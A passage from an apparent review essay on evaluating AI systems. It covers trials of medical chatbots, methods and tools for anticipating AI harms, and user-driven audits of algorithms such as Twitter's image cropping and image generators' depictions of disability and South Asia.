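All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt that this would necessarily help users. One of them argued in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

Tests of models in use in mid-2026 give some support for this. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) wrote four cases that begin with a vague message, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisning". In that case, the patient later reveals that he takes insulin and has skipped a dose, which could make this a life-threatening emergency. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave self-care advice before learning anything more in 9 of 12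 tests. With a short added instruction to ask questions first, they gave such early advice in none. But the study used only four cases with scripted patients, and the instruction did not reliably make the models ask for the decisive fact.

This is evidence that newer models can still cause the first loss in Bean's experiment and that developers could reduce it with little effort, but it doesn't show how real people would respond.

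Another objection is that Bean's participants were role-playing. Someone with a real headache knows when it started without having to remember a written description, and has a much stronger reason to get the answer right than a participant paid £2.25. But they may also be frightened or confused, which could make them describe their symptoms less accurately. Role-play could therefore have made the chatbots look either worse or better than they are. The control group was role-playing too, so this objection casts less doubt on the comparison between the groups than on the percentages themselves.

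The scoring raises a similar problem because it favours whoever lists more conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Some of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5% might therefore come from models listing more conditions than people did. I put more weight on the result that chatbot users did worse than the control group, because both groups were people.

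### When the answer format changes the result

Research in 2026 has shown how much the format of a test can matter. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. They had required it to choose one of four letters and had not allowed it to ask questions.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same cases to six other models. The original rate came from only four emergency descriptions, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes. With the original wording and format, the six models recommended care that was not urgent enough for these four descriptions 17% of the time. When the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose, the rate rose to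 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter.

Every prose answer counted as a failure had been assigned the letter for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many of these answers told the patient to get seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if a home test result was bad or if they could not do the test. Whether these answers failed depends partly on how someone converts a conditional plan into a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had earlier argued that more natural conversation improves the results, but withdrew that as a general claim after the larger study.

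We therefore can't treat 51.6% as the rate at which ChatGPT Health fails its users. The finding casts less doubt on the results of Bean and colleagues, who recorded the level of care each person chose and did not have to interpret a model's prose. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no human participants, so they could not test whether people would follow the conditional advice. A patient might read "be seen today, and go to emergency if your ketones are high" and remember only the first half.

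The system that researchers test may also differ from the product that people use. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) points out that the same model can have different instructions, tools and safeguards in ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the programming interface that most researchers use.

### Trials with newer models and real patients

Several trials have since tested chatbots with people who had real symptoms or appointments. The trials measured different things, and most had no comparison group without a chatbot.

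| Trial | Participants | Compared with | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 adults imagining symptoms | People without a chatbot | The condition and level of care that the person chose |
| Chen and colleagues | Patients at a hospital in Sichuan | Patients without access | Prescriptions, tests and spending |
| *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) | 13,917 Fitbit users with their own symptoms | Other styles of chatbot | Whether the chatbot's list included the diagnosis |
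| *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) | 100 patients at a Boston clinic | No other patients | Safety, satisfaction and quality of diagnosis |
| Tan and colleagues | 802 adults with appointments | A plainer chatbot | How prepared patients felt, and quality of the conversation |

Breda and colleagues at Google tested a remedy for the loss of information at the start of a conversation. They randomly assigned Fitbit users to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible causes. The interviewing versions were 27.57% more accurate on average. Asking the standard questions that doctors learn worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

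Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users reported a doctor's diagnosis to compare with the chatbot's list, and some may have reported it wrongly. Doctors who read the same conversations were less accurate than the chatbot, but they could not ask their own questions. The main limit on comparing these results with Bean's experiment is that the chatbot was counted as accurate if the right diagnosis was among the five on its list. Bean's models usually mentioned a right answer too, but half the time their users did not adopt it. *SymptomAI* is good evidence that a chatbot can get more information from its users, but it did not test whether they knew what to do afterwards.

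In the Boston study, patients chatted with AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, up to five days before an urgent appointment. Brodeur and colleagues had a doctor watch every conversation live, and no doctor had to stop a conversation for safety. The system's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases. Independent reviewers rated its diagnoses about as good as those of the patients' own doctors, but rated its treatment plans less practical and less cost-effective than the doctors' plans.

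According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations and found one made-up statement. They spoke to each patient immediately afterwards, so the study cannot show what patients would have done with an uncorrected mistake. Google announced the journal version under the title *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026), but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the chatbot improved those relationships.

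The Sichuan trial had a group without access, but it did not test whether patients understood their symptoms better. No published trial seems to have repeated Bean's full comparison with the leading models of late 2026. Such a trial would give some people with new symptoms a current chatbot and leave others to their usual sources, then record what each person decided to do and whether it was right. There is good evidence that the models of 2024 don't help the public judge their symptoms, but whether today's models do will remain uncertain until someone runs that trial.

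### What user studies miss

A user study provides evidence only about the people in it, and safety rules often narrow that group. The Boston study required patients to have English as their primary language, an account on the clinic's website and a device other than a phone. It excluded pregnant women and anyone with a mental health complaint. These precautions are sensible for an early study, but they exclude people with only a phone and little English, who may depend on a chatbot more than most.

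People who never use the system are even easier to miss. A trial of a symptom chatbot might record whether the user went to hospital, but not whether her daughter took a day off work to drive her there. Field observation does better because a researcher in a waiting room can see people who weren't recruited for the study. In Thailand, the researchers learned about the burden of referrals largely from nurses, who knew how far their patients would have to travel.

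Effects that develop slowly can only be detected by longer studies. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before the change and in 22.4% afterwards. The doctors may have come to rely on the software, although a change in the mix of patients or a heavier workload could also explain some of the drop. A trial that compared one colonoscopy with AI to one without would not have detected any loss of skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments for people who use an algorithm repeatedly.

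Some effects appear only when a great many people use a system. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical chatbots, cites a survey in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to decide whether to see a provider. If a chatbot leads one user in a hundred to book an appointment she doesn't need, a trial with 600 users would produce six such appointments, too few for any clinic to notice or for most statistical tests to detect. A million users a month would produce 10,000, and the people who wait longer as a result would include many who have never used the chatbot.

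A randomised experiment would not reveal this delay even if it ran for years. Its two groups use the same clinics, so the queue grows equally for both. To detect the delay, researchers would have to compare whole towns or regions, giving the chatbot to some and not to others.

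## Can harms be foreseen before a system is in use?

Comparing whole towns takes years, and millions of people might rely on a symptom chatbot before researchers could show that it had lengthened the queues at clinics. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its effects to see what needs changing, and by the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive.

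One of Collingridge's cases was lead in petrol. Oil companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and car makers came to design engines that depended on it. Governments that later wanted to remove it had to deal with refineries and millions of cars built to use it. But ignorance was only part of the problem, because several public health experts had warned about leaded petrol by 1925.

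Collingridge had little faith in better forecasts. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to spot and easy to correct. An organisation buying an AI system can follow this advice by signing a short-term contract and keeping its old procedure running. These steps help less when the first mistake does lasting damage, or when the people harmed cannot know that the system was involved.

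### Assessing a technology during its development

Dutch STS researchers proposed another answer in the 1980s, called constructive technology assessment. Until then, technology assessment had mostly meant experts writing reports for politicians. The constructive version brings developers together with users, regulators and critics while the design can still change, and the developers revise it based on what they hear. Johan Schot and Arie Rip set out the approach in *The Past and Future of Constructive Technology Assessment* (1997). The group meets again as the technology develops and can correct its earlier guesses, so the approach does not need one accurate forecast.

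Responsible innovation applies similar thinking to research, including its purpose. In *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013), Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten ask researchers and funders to anticipate effects, examine their own assumptions, involve other people, and change course in response.

Their main example is SPICE, a British project on cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The team wanted to test equipment by pumping water up a hose to a balloon one kilometre above the ground. Before the test could go ahead, the research councils funding it had an independent panel judge the plan against five criteria. The panel was satisfied about safety and compliance with regulations, but wanted more work on how the team would explain the project, review the technology's possible uses and effects, and find out what the public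 thought. The funders postponed the test in September 2011. The project's leader cancelled the test the next year, partly because people connected with the project had applied for a patent.

The test would have passed a review of safety alone, since a spray of water was unlikely to hurt anyone. The panel could ask about the full-scale technology because the funders' criteria covered its purpose and effects, and the team had to answer because the funders could still withhold approval. Nobody built the full-scale version, so the panel's concerns about it were never tested.

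### Cards, stories and invented reviews

Few organisations can convene such a panel for every piece of software. HCI researchers have developed quicker anticipation methods, which are structured ways of imagining a technology's effects before it is in use.

Suppose a housing association is considering software that reads tenants' repair requests and marks each one urgent or routine. Its project team might use the Envisioning Cards, which Batya Friedman and David Hendry published in 2012 as an aid to value sensitive design. Each card has a short exercise about stakeholders, values, time, or what happens when use becomes widespread. A card about time might lead the team to ask who will notice mistakes once the staff who used to judge requests have left. The exercises give the team notes and questions for the design.

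Designers usually answer the questions the cards prompt, though these can be good questions. Scenario writing involves a wider group. For *Anticipating impacts* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Nicholas Diakopoulos and Natali Helberger asked 119 news consumers, content producers and technology developers to write short stories about how generative AI might affect the news. The researchers sorted the harms and remedies in the stories by theme and compared the groups. The housing association could ask tenants, plumbers and call handlers to write similar stories to learn what worries each group, though people who find writing difficult would be less likely to take part.

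Design fiction presents an imagined technology through an invented object, such as an advertisement or a news report. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes one example, a card game called Judgment Call, in which players write reviews of a product as various users might and then discuss them. One player might write a one-star review from a tenant whose boiler failed on a Friday, which gives the team a specific failure to discuss.

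Govers and colleagues also use the Futures Wheel, in which a group writes a change in the middle of a page, repeatedly asks what would happen next, and records each round of consequences in a ring around the last. For example, if the repair software became normal, tenants might learn that the word "dangerous" brings a plumber sooner. More tenants would then use the word, and staff might stop believing those who meant it.

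These methods all take time and need someone to organise them, which may be why few technologists use them. *BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) cites interviews with 20 computer science researchers, none of whom actively used such tools. Several research teams have therefore built software that automates part of the work of imagining harms.

### A grid of people and failures

*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) adapts the ethical matrix, a grid first designed for debates about biotechnology in food. In this version, the rows are stakeholders and the columns are ways an AI system can fail. The user describes the system, and a language model suggests stakeholders, which the user can edit. For each combination of stakeholder and failure, the program writes an unfinished story addressed to "you". One might read, "Imagine you live below a tenant who reports a leak, and the software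 wrongly marks it routine. You may be harmed because..." Paid online workers and a language model complete the sentence. Someone then sorts the answers into types of harm and reviews them.

A small grid for the repair software might look like this.

| Stakeholder | Software marks a routine request urgent | Software marks an urgent request routine |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant who sent the request | Misses a day's work for a visit that could have waited | Spends a weekend without heating |
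| Neighbour downstairs | Waits longer for his own repair | Has water coming through the ceiling |
| Plumber on call | Gets up at night for a dripping tap | Faces an angry tenant and a bigger job |
| Housing officer | Spends the emergency budget too soon | Takes the blame for a decision she did not make |

The neighbour has sent no request, so a study of the software's users would leave him out. Using the grid, the team has to consider him twice. The grid also separates two kinds of error that a single accuracy figure would combine. In this case, most people would probably prefer too many emergency visits to too few.

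Buçinca and colleagues used sixteen columns because they also varied whether an error was severe, whether it was repeated, and whether the story named a type of harm. Describing errors as severe or repeated did not significantly change the kinds of harm people suggested. The wording may have been too subtle, since some stories differed only in saying "posts" instead of "a post". Repetition would matter a great deal for the repair software, because if it consistently underrated requests written in poor English, the same families would wait every time.

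The columns list only failures, so the grid can miss harm from software that works as intended. A tenant who cannot write and has always phoned might wait longer once staff deal with written requests first. The team would have to add a column for this delay and think of that tenant to add a row.

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) replaced the failures with five sources of bias, such as training data that underrepresents some people or use in a setting the system was not designed for. They combined each bias with four stakeholders in hiring and four in medical diagnosis to produce 40 short stories. University students read two stories each and chose up to two likely harms for each from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' categories. The program kept any harm chosen by at least half of a story's readers, or the most frequently chosen harms if none reached half.

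This links a harm to a decision that developers can still change, such as what data to collect. But respondents could not report a harm missing from the list, and Tantalaki and colleagues had removed harms to society at large because these are hard to trace to a single decision. One of the four stakeholders in diagnosis was "marginalized patient groups", but the answers show what students expected to happen to these patients, who might have answered differently themselves.

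### Searching for similar accidents

Other tools start from harms that have already happened. BLIP collects articles from four technology magazines, and a language model picks out the harmful consequences, summarises them and sorts them by the part of life they affect, such as health or politics. Researchers can browse the summaries for their own field. When Pang and colleagues checked 50 summaries against the articles, 42 were accurate.

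Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) built Farsight, a tool for people who create AI applications by writing instructions for a language model. It displays the reports in the AI Incident Database that are most similar to the user's instructions. A language model then generates possible uses of the application, people each use might affect and harms to them, in a tree that the user can edit. For an application meant to detect toxic text, one of the generated uses was screening job applicants. One study participant then reasoned that the application might reject more applicants from underrepresented groups and undermine the company's diversity hiring.

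*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) is designed to find past incidents that are relevant to a new product even when the two are described in different words. A language model describes each product and incident by eight features, including the type of technology, the setting and the intended users. A second model ranks 2,034 incidents by how many features they share with the new product and how similar the descriptions are. The user sees the top five, with an imagined version of each for the new product, ratings of likelihood, harm and urgency, and possible remedies. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the program suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations.

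Reported incidents have the advantage of being real, but a technology magazine would probably never report a fault in repair software that left a few tenants cold for a weekend. The original eight features in RiskLens also left out vulnerable groups. Two participants mentioned such groups while sketching how they would assess a product's risks, before seeing the tool's suggestions. Tang and colleagues later added a feature for vulnerable groups.

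### Longer lists and better forecasts

The tools' developers have tested them in quite different ways.

| Study | Tool | Participants | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues | AHA! | 98 online workers, and GPT-3 | Workers or model alone | 11 to 19 kinds of harm per stakeholder together, 8 to 14 from either alone |
| Pang and colleagues | BLIP | 9 researchers | Memory, then a web search | 6.11 harms from memory, 3.88 more from searching, 7.00 more from BLIP |
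| Wang and colleagues | Farsight | 42 people who write instructions for AI | A written guide | About 4 more harms than with the guide |
| Tantalaki and colleagues | ECHO | 251 students, and GPT-4 | No other method | A grid of the harms that people linked to each bias |
| Tang and colleagues | RiskLens | 21 people familiar with AI | Their own earlier plans | Higher self-ratings on all 11 measures |

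People seem to list more harms with help, though the study designs may explain some of the gains. Buçinca and colleagues collected three answers to each story from workers and three from GPT-3, so the combined pool had twice as many answers as either alone. In the BLIP study, everyone used BLIP last, after running out of ideas twice. Listing seven more harms at that point is impressive, but participants also spent longer on BLIP than on the web search, and another new source might have helped as much. The RiskLens study had no control group, so participants might have rated their plans higher only because they had spent more time on them.

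Farsight has the strongest evidence, because Wang and colleagues randomly assigned people to tools and tested them again without help. Those who had used Farsight listed 2.42 more harms than before, while those who had used the guide listed about the same number. Farsight users also thought more about people who do not use a product. But when the tool suggested that students without a maths app might feel left behind, some participants objected to counting harm from *not* having an AI feature.

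Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the paper, judged the harms listed with Farsight to be no more likely or severe than those listed with the guide. But the raters barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity on a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Ratings this inconsistent could easily hide a real difference in either direction.

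A longer list can also be a worse forecast. Suppose five harms occur in the repair software's first year. One team had listed 10 harms, including three of the five, and another had listed 40, including four. The second team foresaw only one more of the harms that occurred, but it gave its colleagues 36 harms that did not occur to review, instead of seven. All nine professionals who tried AHA! found harms they thought they would have missed, but several worried that reviewing a long list would become a demanding job.

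None of these studies checked whether the listed harms later occurred. For the RiskLens study, Tang and colleagues trained a model on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. In 85.3% of cases, GPT-4o judged the model's top incident more relevant than one found by comparing descriptions. This shows that the ranking still looked sensible for newer products, but the study didn't test whether those products went on to cause similar harm. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the model, although human judgments matched its own in 86% of 50 earlier comparisons.

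Warnings sometimes come true. In July 2020 a British parliamentary committee warned that the system for replacing cancelled school exams might disadvantage poorer pupils. The following month an algorithm lowered many students' expected grades. Buçinca and colleagues report that it harmed poorer students most and that the government withdrew the results. But we can't judge how reliable forecasting is from a few successes without also counting the false alarms and the harms that nobody predicted.

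In *Auditing the precision and accuracy of environmental impact predictions in Australia* (1991), Ralf Buckley compared measurable forecasts in official environmental assessments with the results of later monitoring. The forecasts were 44% accurate on average, where 100% would mean that the forecast matched the measurement, and only 33% accurate when the impact proved worse than expected. Forecasts of an AI system's social effects may well be less accurate, because humiliation and lost trust are harder to measure than the quantities in Buckley's study, such as pollution. They would also be harder to check, because a team that takes a warning seriously may prevent the harm, making the forecast appear wrong.

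### Can a language model speak for an affected group?

AHA! and ECHO use language models alongside people, but other methods replace the people with simulated participants. Simulated participants are cheap to run, don't get tired and can represent hundreds of roles. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) uses a network of them to consider the risks of companion chatbots.

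The program starts with a few roles, such as developer, user and regulator. A model playing each role names others who affect the system or are affected by it, and those new roles name more, much as in snowball sampling. The program groups the roles into clusters, with a few links between clusters. Each simulated stakeholder then reads the risks suggested by the roles linked to it and suggests its own. The program can favour risks from roles that connect otherwise separate clusters. A simulated parent, for example, raised the risk that a child would come to rely on the chatbot and fail to develop friendships.

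Outside experts gave that risk the highest score for novelty, although Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier research had documented it. The experts scored only risks that had come up both in the simulations and in earlier workshops with 45 AI practitioners, so the scores cannot show that the simulations found anything the practitioners had missed. The simulations matched only 108 of the practitioners' 244 risks, or 44%. Because the practitioners were also guessing, this figure measures agreement between two forecasts.

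Simulations that misrepresent the people they stand for can do more damage than missing a risk. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), by Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson, gives two reasons to expect language models to misrepresent people. Training text rarely identifies its author, so a model asked to answer as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, which removes much of the disagreement within a group. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups and found both problems. *CoMPosT* (2023), by Myra Cheng, Tiziano Piccardi and Diyi Yang, found that GPT-4's simulations of political and marginalised groups were especially prone to caricature. The simulated patients in Bean and colleagues' medical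 trial were also far more uniform than real ones.

Simulations based on particular people can do better. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave the transcripts to a language model. The model reproduced people's answers to a standard social survey 85% as accurately as they reproduced their own answers two weeks later. But an evaluator cannot use this method to look for harm to a group that nobody has interviewed. Survey answers are also easier to reproduce than a detail nobody has thought to ask about, such as the Cumbrian farmers' knowledge that hill sheep lose condition behind fences.

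Defenders of these tools mostly accept such limits and say that the simulation should prompt human thought, not replace it. Zhou and colleagues warn that organisations must not give auditors simulated opinions in place of testimony from real stakeholders. Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division of labour in the subtitle of *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, "AI Agents for Breadth, Experts for Judgment".

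Some evidence supports this defence. Zhou and colleagues gave 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, a starting list of risks and asked them to make a Futures Wheel. Teams given the simulation's list wrote down an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams given the practitioners' list. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate risks, so the whole difference came from later consequences. The researchers counted and sorted the risks but did not rate their quality, and with only 11 teams, a few talkative people could have affected the averages.

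AI help may also be least useful where a mistake would be most serious. Govers and colleagues ran ten workshops with 54 people, some of whom had an AI assistant. The assistant improved assessments of a companion chatbot but did little for assessments of a system for allocating donated kidneys, where specialist knowledge mattered more. Participants preferred to come up with their own ideas first and used the assistant more to sort them and find remedies.

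That order seems sensible, because a starting list can narrow people's thinking as well as extend it. In the experiment with chatbot users, teams with the simulation's list found more risks in most categories but slightly fewer about privacy and security. If a list caricatured disabled tenants, a team might spend its meeting elaborating on the caricature. The housing association could avoid this by asking disabled tenants what worries them before showing anyone a simulated answer.

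### Does speculation distract from present problems?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to much of this work before language models made it easy. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised a style of argument common at the time in the ethics of nanotechnology. Writers argued that "if" some remarkable device became possible, society must "then" do something about it, and so they treated an unlikely future as an urgent problem. Nordmann thought that people have a limited amount of ethical concern, and that directing it at such futures leaves less for what is already happening.

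Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that probability should not be the only guide. An unlikely event may deserve attention if it would be bad enough, and nobody can judge how bad it would be without thinking about it. She is right about catastrophes, but most entries on a generated list are unlikely and minor. Farsight generated a scenario in which scammers use a maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some participants found this unrealistic and useless, while others said even far-fetched ideas helped them think of better ones.

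Another reply is that people can anticipate harms without predicting them. Tantalaki and colleagues draw on anticipatory governance, an STS approach to exploring plausible effects early without claiming to know which will occur. This answers the charge of false certainty, but exploring still takes time that a team could spend on existing complaints.

Nordmann's objection is weaker against tools that start from reported incidents, because those problems have already hurt someone. An organisation can go further and start with its own records. The housing association could look up last winter's emergencies that its staff marked as routine and ask the tenants what happened. Some of those tenants need help now, whether or not the association buys the software. Their requests would also be a good first test of the software, which might misjudge the same ones.

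## What do affected groups find when they examine a system themselves?

Besides describing past emergencies, the housing association's tenants could type repair requests into the software and see which ones it marked as routine. In a user-driven audit, ordinary users decide what to test and what counts as harm. Users often start one without being asked, after a product they already use does something strange.

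*Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) collects 15 cases of users auditing algorithms and describes four stages. Someone notices a problem during normal use, they tell other people, the group suggests and tests explanations, and ideally the company fixes the fault. Some audits never reach the last stage.

### A cropped photograph on Twitter

In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, was trying to find out why Zoom failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a picture of their video call on Twitter, with the two men side by side. Twitter automatically cropped large pictures to make previews, and the preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

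Other users began their own tests. One put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, a white senator, at opposite ends of a long picture, so that the preview had room for only one of them. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Someone suggested that this was because his tie was red and Obama's was blue, so the tester switched the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Others tested cartoon characters, dogs and different backgrounds.

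Twitter apologised within days. It later explained that the software predicted which part of a picture people would look at first. In May 2021 it stopped cropping pictures this way, and that summer it published the code and held a competition to find other faults in it.

Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues think the tests missed the problem because people used the software in ways its developers had not anticipated. Testers may also lack the background to recognise a harm. A team at one company spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software, then learned from users that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches.

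The size of the bias may be another reason. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a study by Twitter's own researchers, found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people. A limited test could easily miss an effect that small. The users' most striking examples made the bias look much larger, but the users were right about its direction.

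### Which audits lead to a fix

Few audits end as well as this one. Shen and colleagues contrast it with three others. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Li, Kingsley and colleagues, 2023) examines two more of the audits in the table.

| What users noticed | Their evidence | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter's previews cut out Black people | Many tests, and the company later confirmed a bias | Twitter removed the automatic crop |
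| A Twitter preview cut off two women's heads but neither man's | A few examples | Few people joined in, and nothing changed at the time |
| Booking.com never scored a hotel below 2.5 out of 10 | Any reviewer could reproduce it | Little publicity, but the company later lowered the minimum to 1 |
| Yelp seemed to hide good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising | Business owners' reports | Nearly 700 lawsuits, none successful |
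| Apple Card gave some husbands far more credit than their wives | Couples' accounts of their own limits | A regulator investigated and found no illegal discrimination |
| The Portrait AI app made people of colour look white | Users' own portraits | An apology in the app's description, but no fix by 2023 |

The evidence against Booking.com was among the strongest, because a guest could choose the lowest mark for everything and see that the total was still 2.5. But guests could communicate only through their hotel reviews. Yelp's business owners had a discussion forum and their livelihoods at stake, and they attracted far more attention with weaker evidence. An evaluator who judges products by how much attention complaints attract could therefore wrongly conclude that the case against Yelp was stronger.

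Li, Kingsley and colleagues studied who did what in four audits, using software to sort 17,984 tweets by the role each played. In the Twitter case, 69% of the tweets were mostly emotional reactions, 10% offered evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. Only about 6% of the 10,160 participants posted more than once. The people who reached the largest audience tended to have many followers already, and they were mostly not the people who posted most.

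The researchers argue that the angry one-line tweets mattered because they got the attention of journalists and, through them, the company. That seems likely, though four well-known cases cannot show that it is generally true. If it is, a group with few followers may find a serious fault and get no response.

The harder problem is getting access to the system. Anyone could test Twitter's by uploading a picture, but a couple could test Apple Card only by applying for credit, which might affect their credit rating. A family assessed by a child-welfare prediction system usually cannot test it at all, and may not know it exists. User-driven audits therefore work better for direct stakeholders in consumer products than for the indirect stakeholders a developer is most likely to overlook.

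### Users in a company's own tests

A company could avoid some of these problems by inviting users to test its product. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (Deng, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 12 people at nine technology companies who had tried this. They wanted users to find what their own teams missed, and some also wanted evidence to persuade colleagues that fairness work was worth doing.

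The interviewees had trouble recruiting people with the relevant experience and working out how to reward them. Users needed some guidance, but too much of it led them to look only where the company had already looked. Inside the company, the interviewees faced concerns about bad publicity, privacy and legal risk, as well as a profit motive that worked against protecting small groups.

Combining the users' answers was also difficult. Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's reply, and the only wheelchair user among them finds it demeaning. With a majority vote, the company would record the reply as harmless by nine to one and discard the opinion it had recruited her to give. Disaggregated evaluation avoids this if the company recruits enough wheelchair users.

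Several research teams have built tools to help people examine systems themselves. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WeAudit*, began by watching 11 people look for bias in an image generator. One asked for "an African man and his car", then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to see what changed. People found more when they tested places they had lived in or jobs they knew, but most did not think to do this until the researchers told them to. Inviting members of a group to test a system is therefore not enough to benefit from what they know.

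With WeAudit, users compare the results of two requests side by side, reflect on their own experience, and write and discuss reports. Forty-five people used it for three weeks to test the image generator Stable Diffusion. Ten practitioners who saw the results found them useful and could imagine using the tool at work. Their response is encouraging, but it does not show that a company would fix the problems users reported.

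A successor, *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), adds AI agents. One agent suggests what to test, another points out possible failures, a third drafts the user's report and a fourth combines the reports for the company. The agents could save a lot of work, but their suggestions could narrow what users look for, as a ready-made list of harms can.

### Disabled people and a storytelling chatbot

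Researchers can also ask a group to examine a system together. In *I wouldn't say offensive but* (Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues, 2023), 56 people with disabilities tested a chatbot in 19 online focus groups. Twenty were blind, 19 had difficulty with mobility, and others had difficulty with hearing, speech or memory. Each group started with prompts such as "Tell me a story about a person with disabilities doing their job", then asked the chatbot whatever they liked.

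In one of the chatbot's stories, a man in a wheelchair could not cross the street because there was no ramp, so a little girl carried him. In another, a man with no legs became a successful comedian and bought two new legs. When a group asked about invisible disabilities, the chatbot described a girl with no arms or legs.

Participants rarely called the stories offensive, but they objected that disabled characters were passive, lonely or waiting for a cure, and that strangers handled these characters without asking. One participant, who uses a wheelchair, said people push him out of their way in grocery stores. Others recognised "inspiration porn", their term for stories that use disabled people to make everyone else feel good.

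Standard tests at the time scored text for toxicity, hatred or insults. The story about the little girl contains none of these and could easily pass as heartwarming. In a follow-up survey, participants proposed 33 other things to rate, including whether a reply was dehumanising or violated a character's autonomy. They wanted these rated in addition to toxicity.

The researchers wrote the opening prompts to get the chatbot talking about disability, so the study cannot show how often such stories would appear in ordinary use. The chatbot is also several generations old. But *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), reviewing later research, reports that disabled people also complained of a fixation on wheelchairs in image generators, and that other researchers found a GPT-based résumé screener penalised credentials related to disability. The review also describes disabled people who rely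 on chatbots and value them highly, including autistic workers who use them for help with communication.

Later studies of whether language models can recognise prejudice against disabled people have had mixed results. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) found that models identified some of it, but their explanations made wrong assumptions and sounded judgmental. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), disabled participants agreed with notes written by GPT-4o as often as with notes by trained members of the disability community. Models may therefore help check text for harms that people have already described. *DisaBench* (2026) offers a framework for testing language models for disability harms with disabled people's participation.

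### Pictures of South Asia

Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *AI's Regimes of Representation*, asked a similar question about image generators. They recruited 15 people with knowledge of Pakistan, 13 of India and eight of Bangladesh. In a first focus group, participants discussed what makes a picture of their culture good or bad, then suggested landmarks, historical figures and events to test. The researchers turned the suggestions into 120 prompts for four image generators, and participants judged the resulting pictures in a second focus group.

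The researchers reworded prompts to avoid failures unrelated to culture. For example, "A day in Lahore" might produce a picture of daylight, so they changed it to "People spending their day in Lahore".

Participants found three kinds of failure. The generators sometimes could not depict a subject at all, which matters when the subject has a recognised appearance, like Lahore's Badshahi Mosque. They also defaulted to whichever culture was dominant and repeated stereotypes. Participants recognised an outsider's view of South Asia that they already knew from other media.

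Existing tests mostly used measures that researchers had chosen in advance. A test that counts the men and women in a set of pictures, or compares their skin tones, would not detect a badly drawn mosque. To detect that, the test's designers would have to know that the mosque mattered and what it looks like.

All of the South Asian participants spoke English and 17 of the 36 were academic researchers, so Qadri and colleagues think they largely represented urban and upper-class people. The study did not recruit by caste or class. It could show that a generator defaults to a dominant culture, but someone from a poorer or more rural community might have noticed defaults that these participants missed because they shared them.

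### Nine countries test four language models

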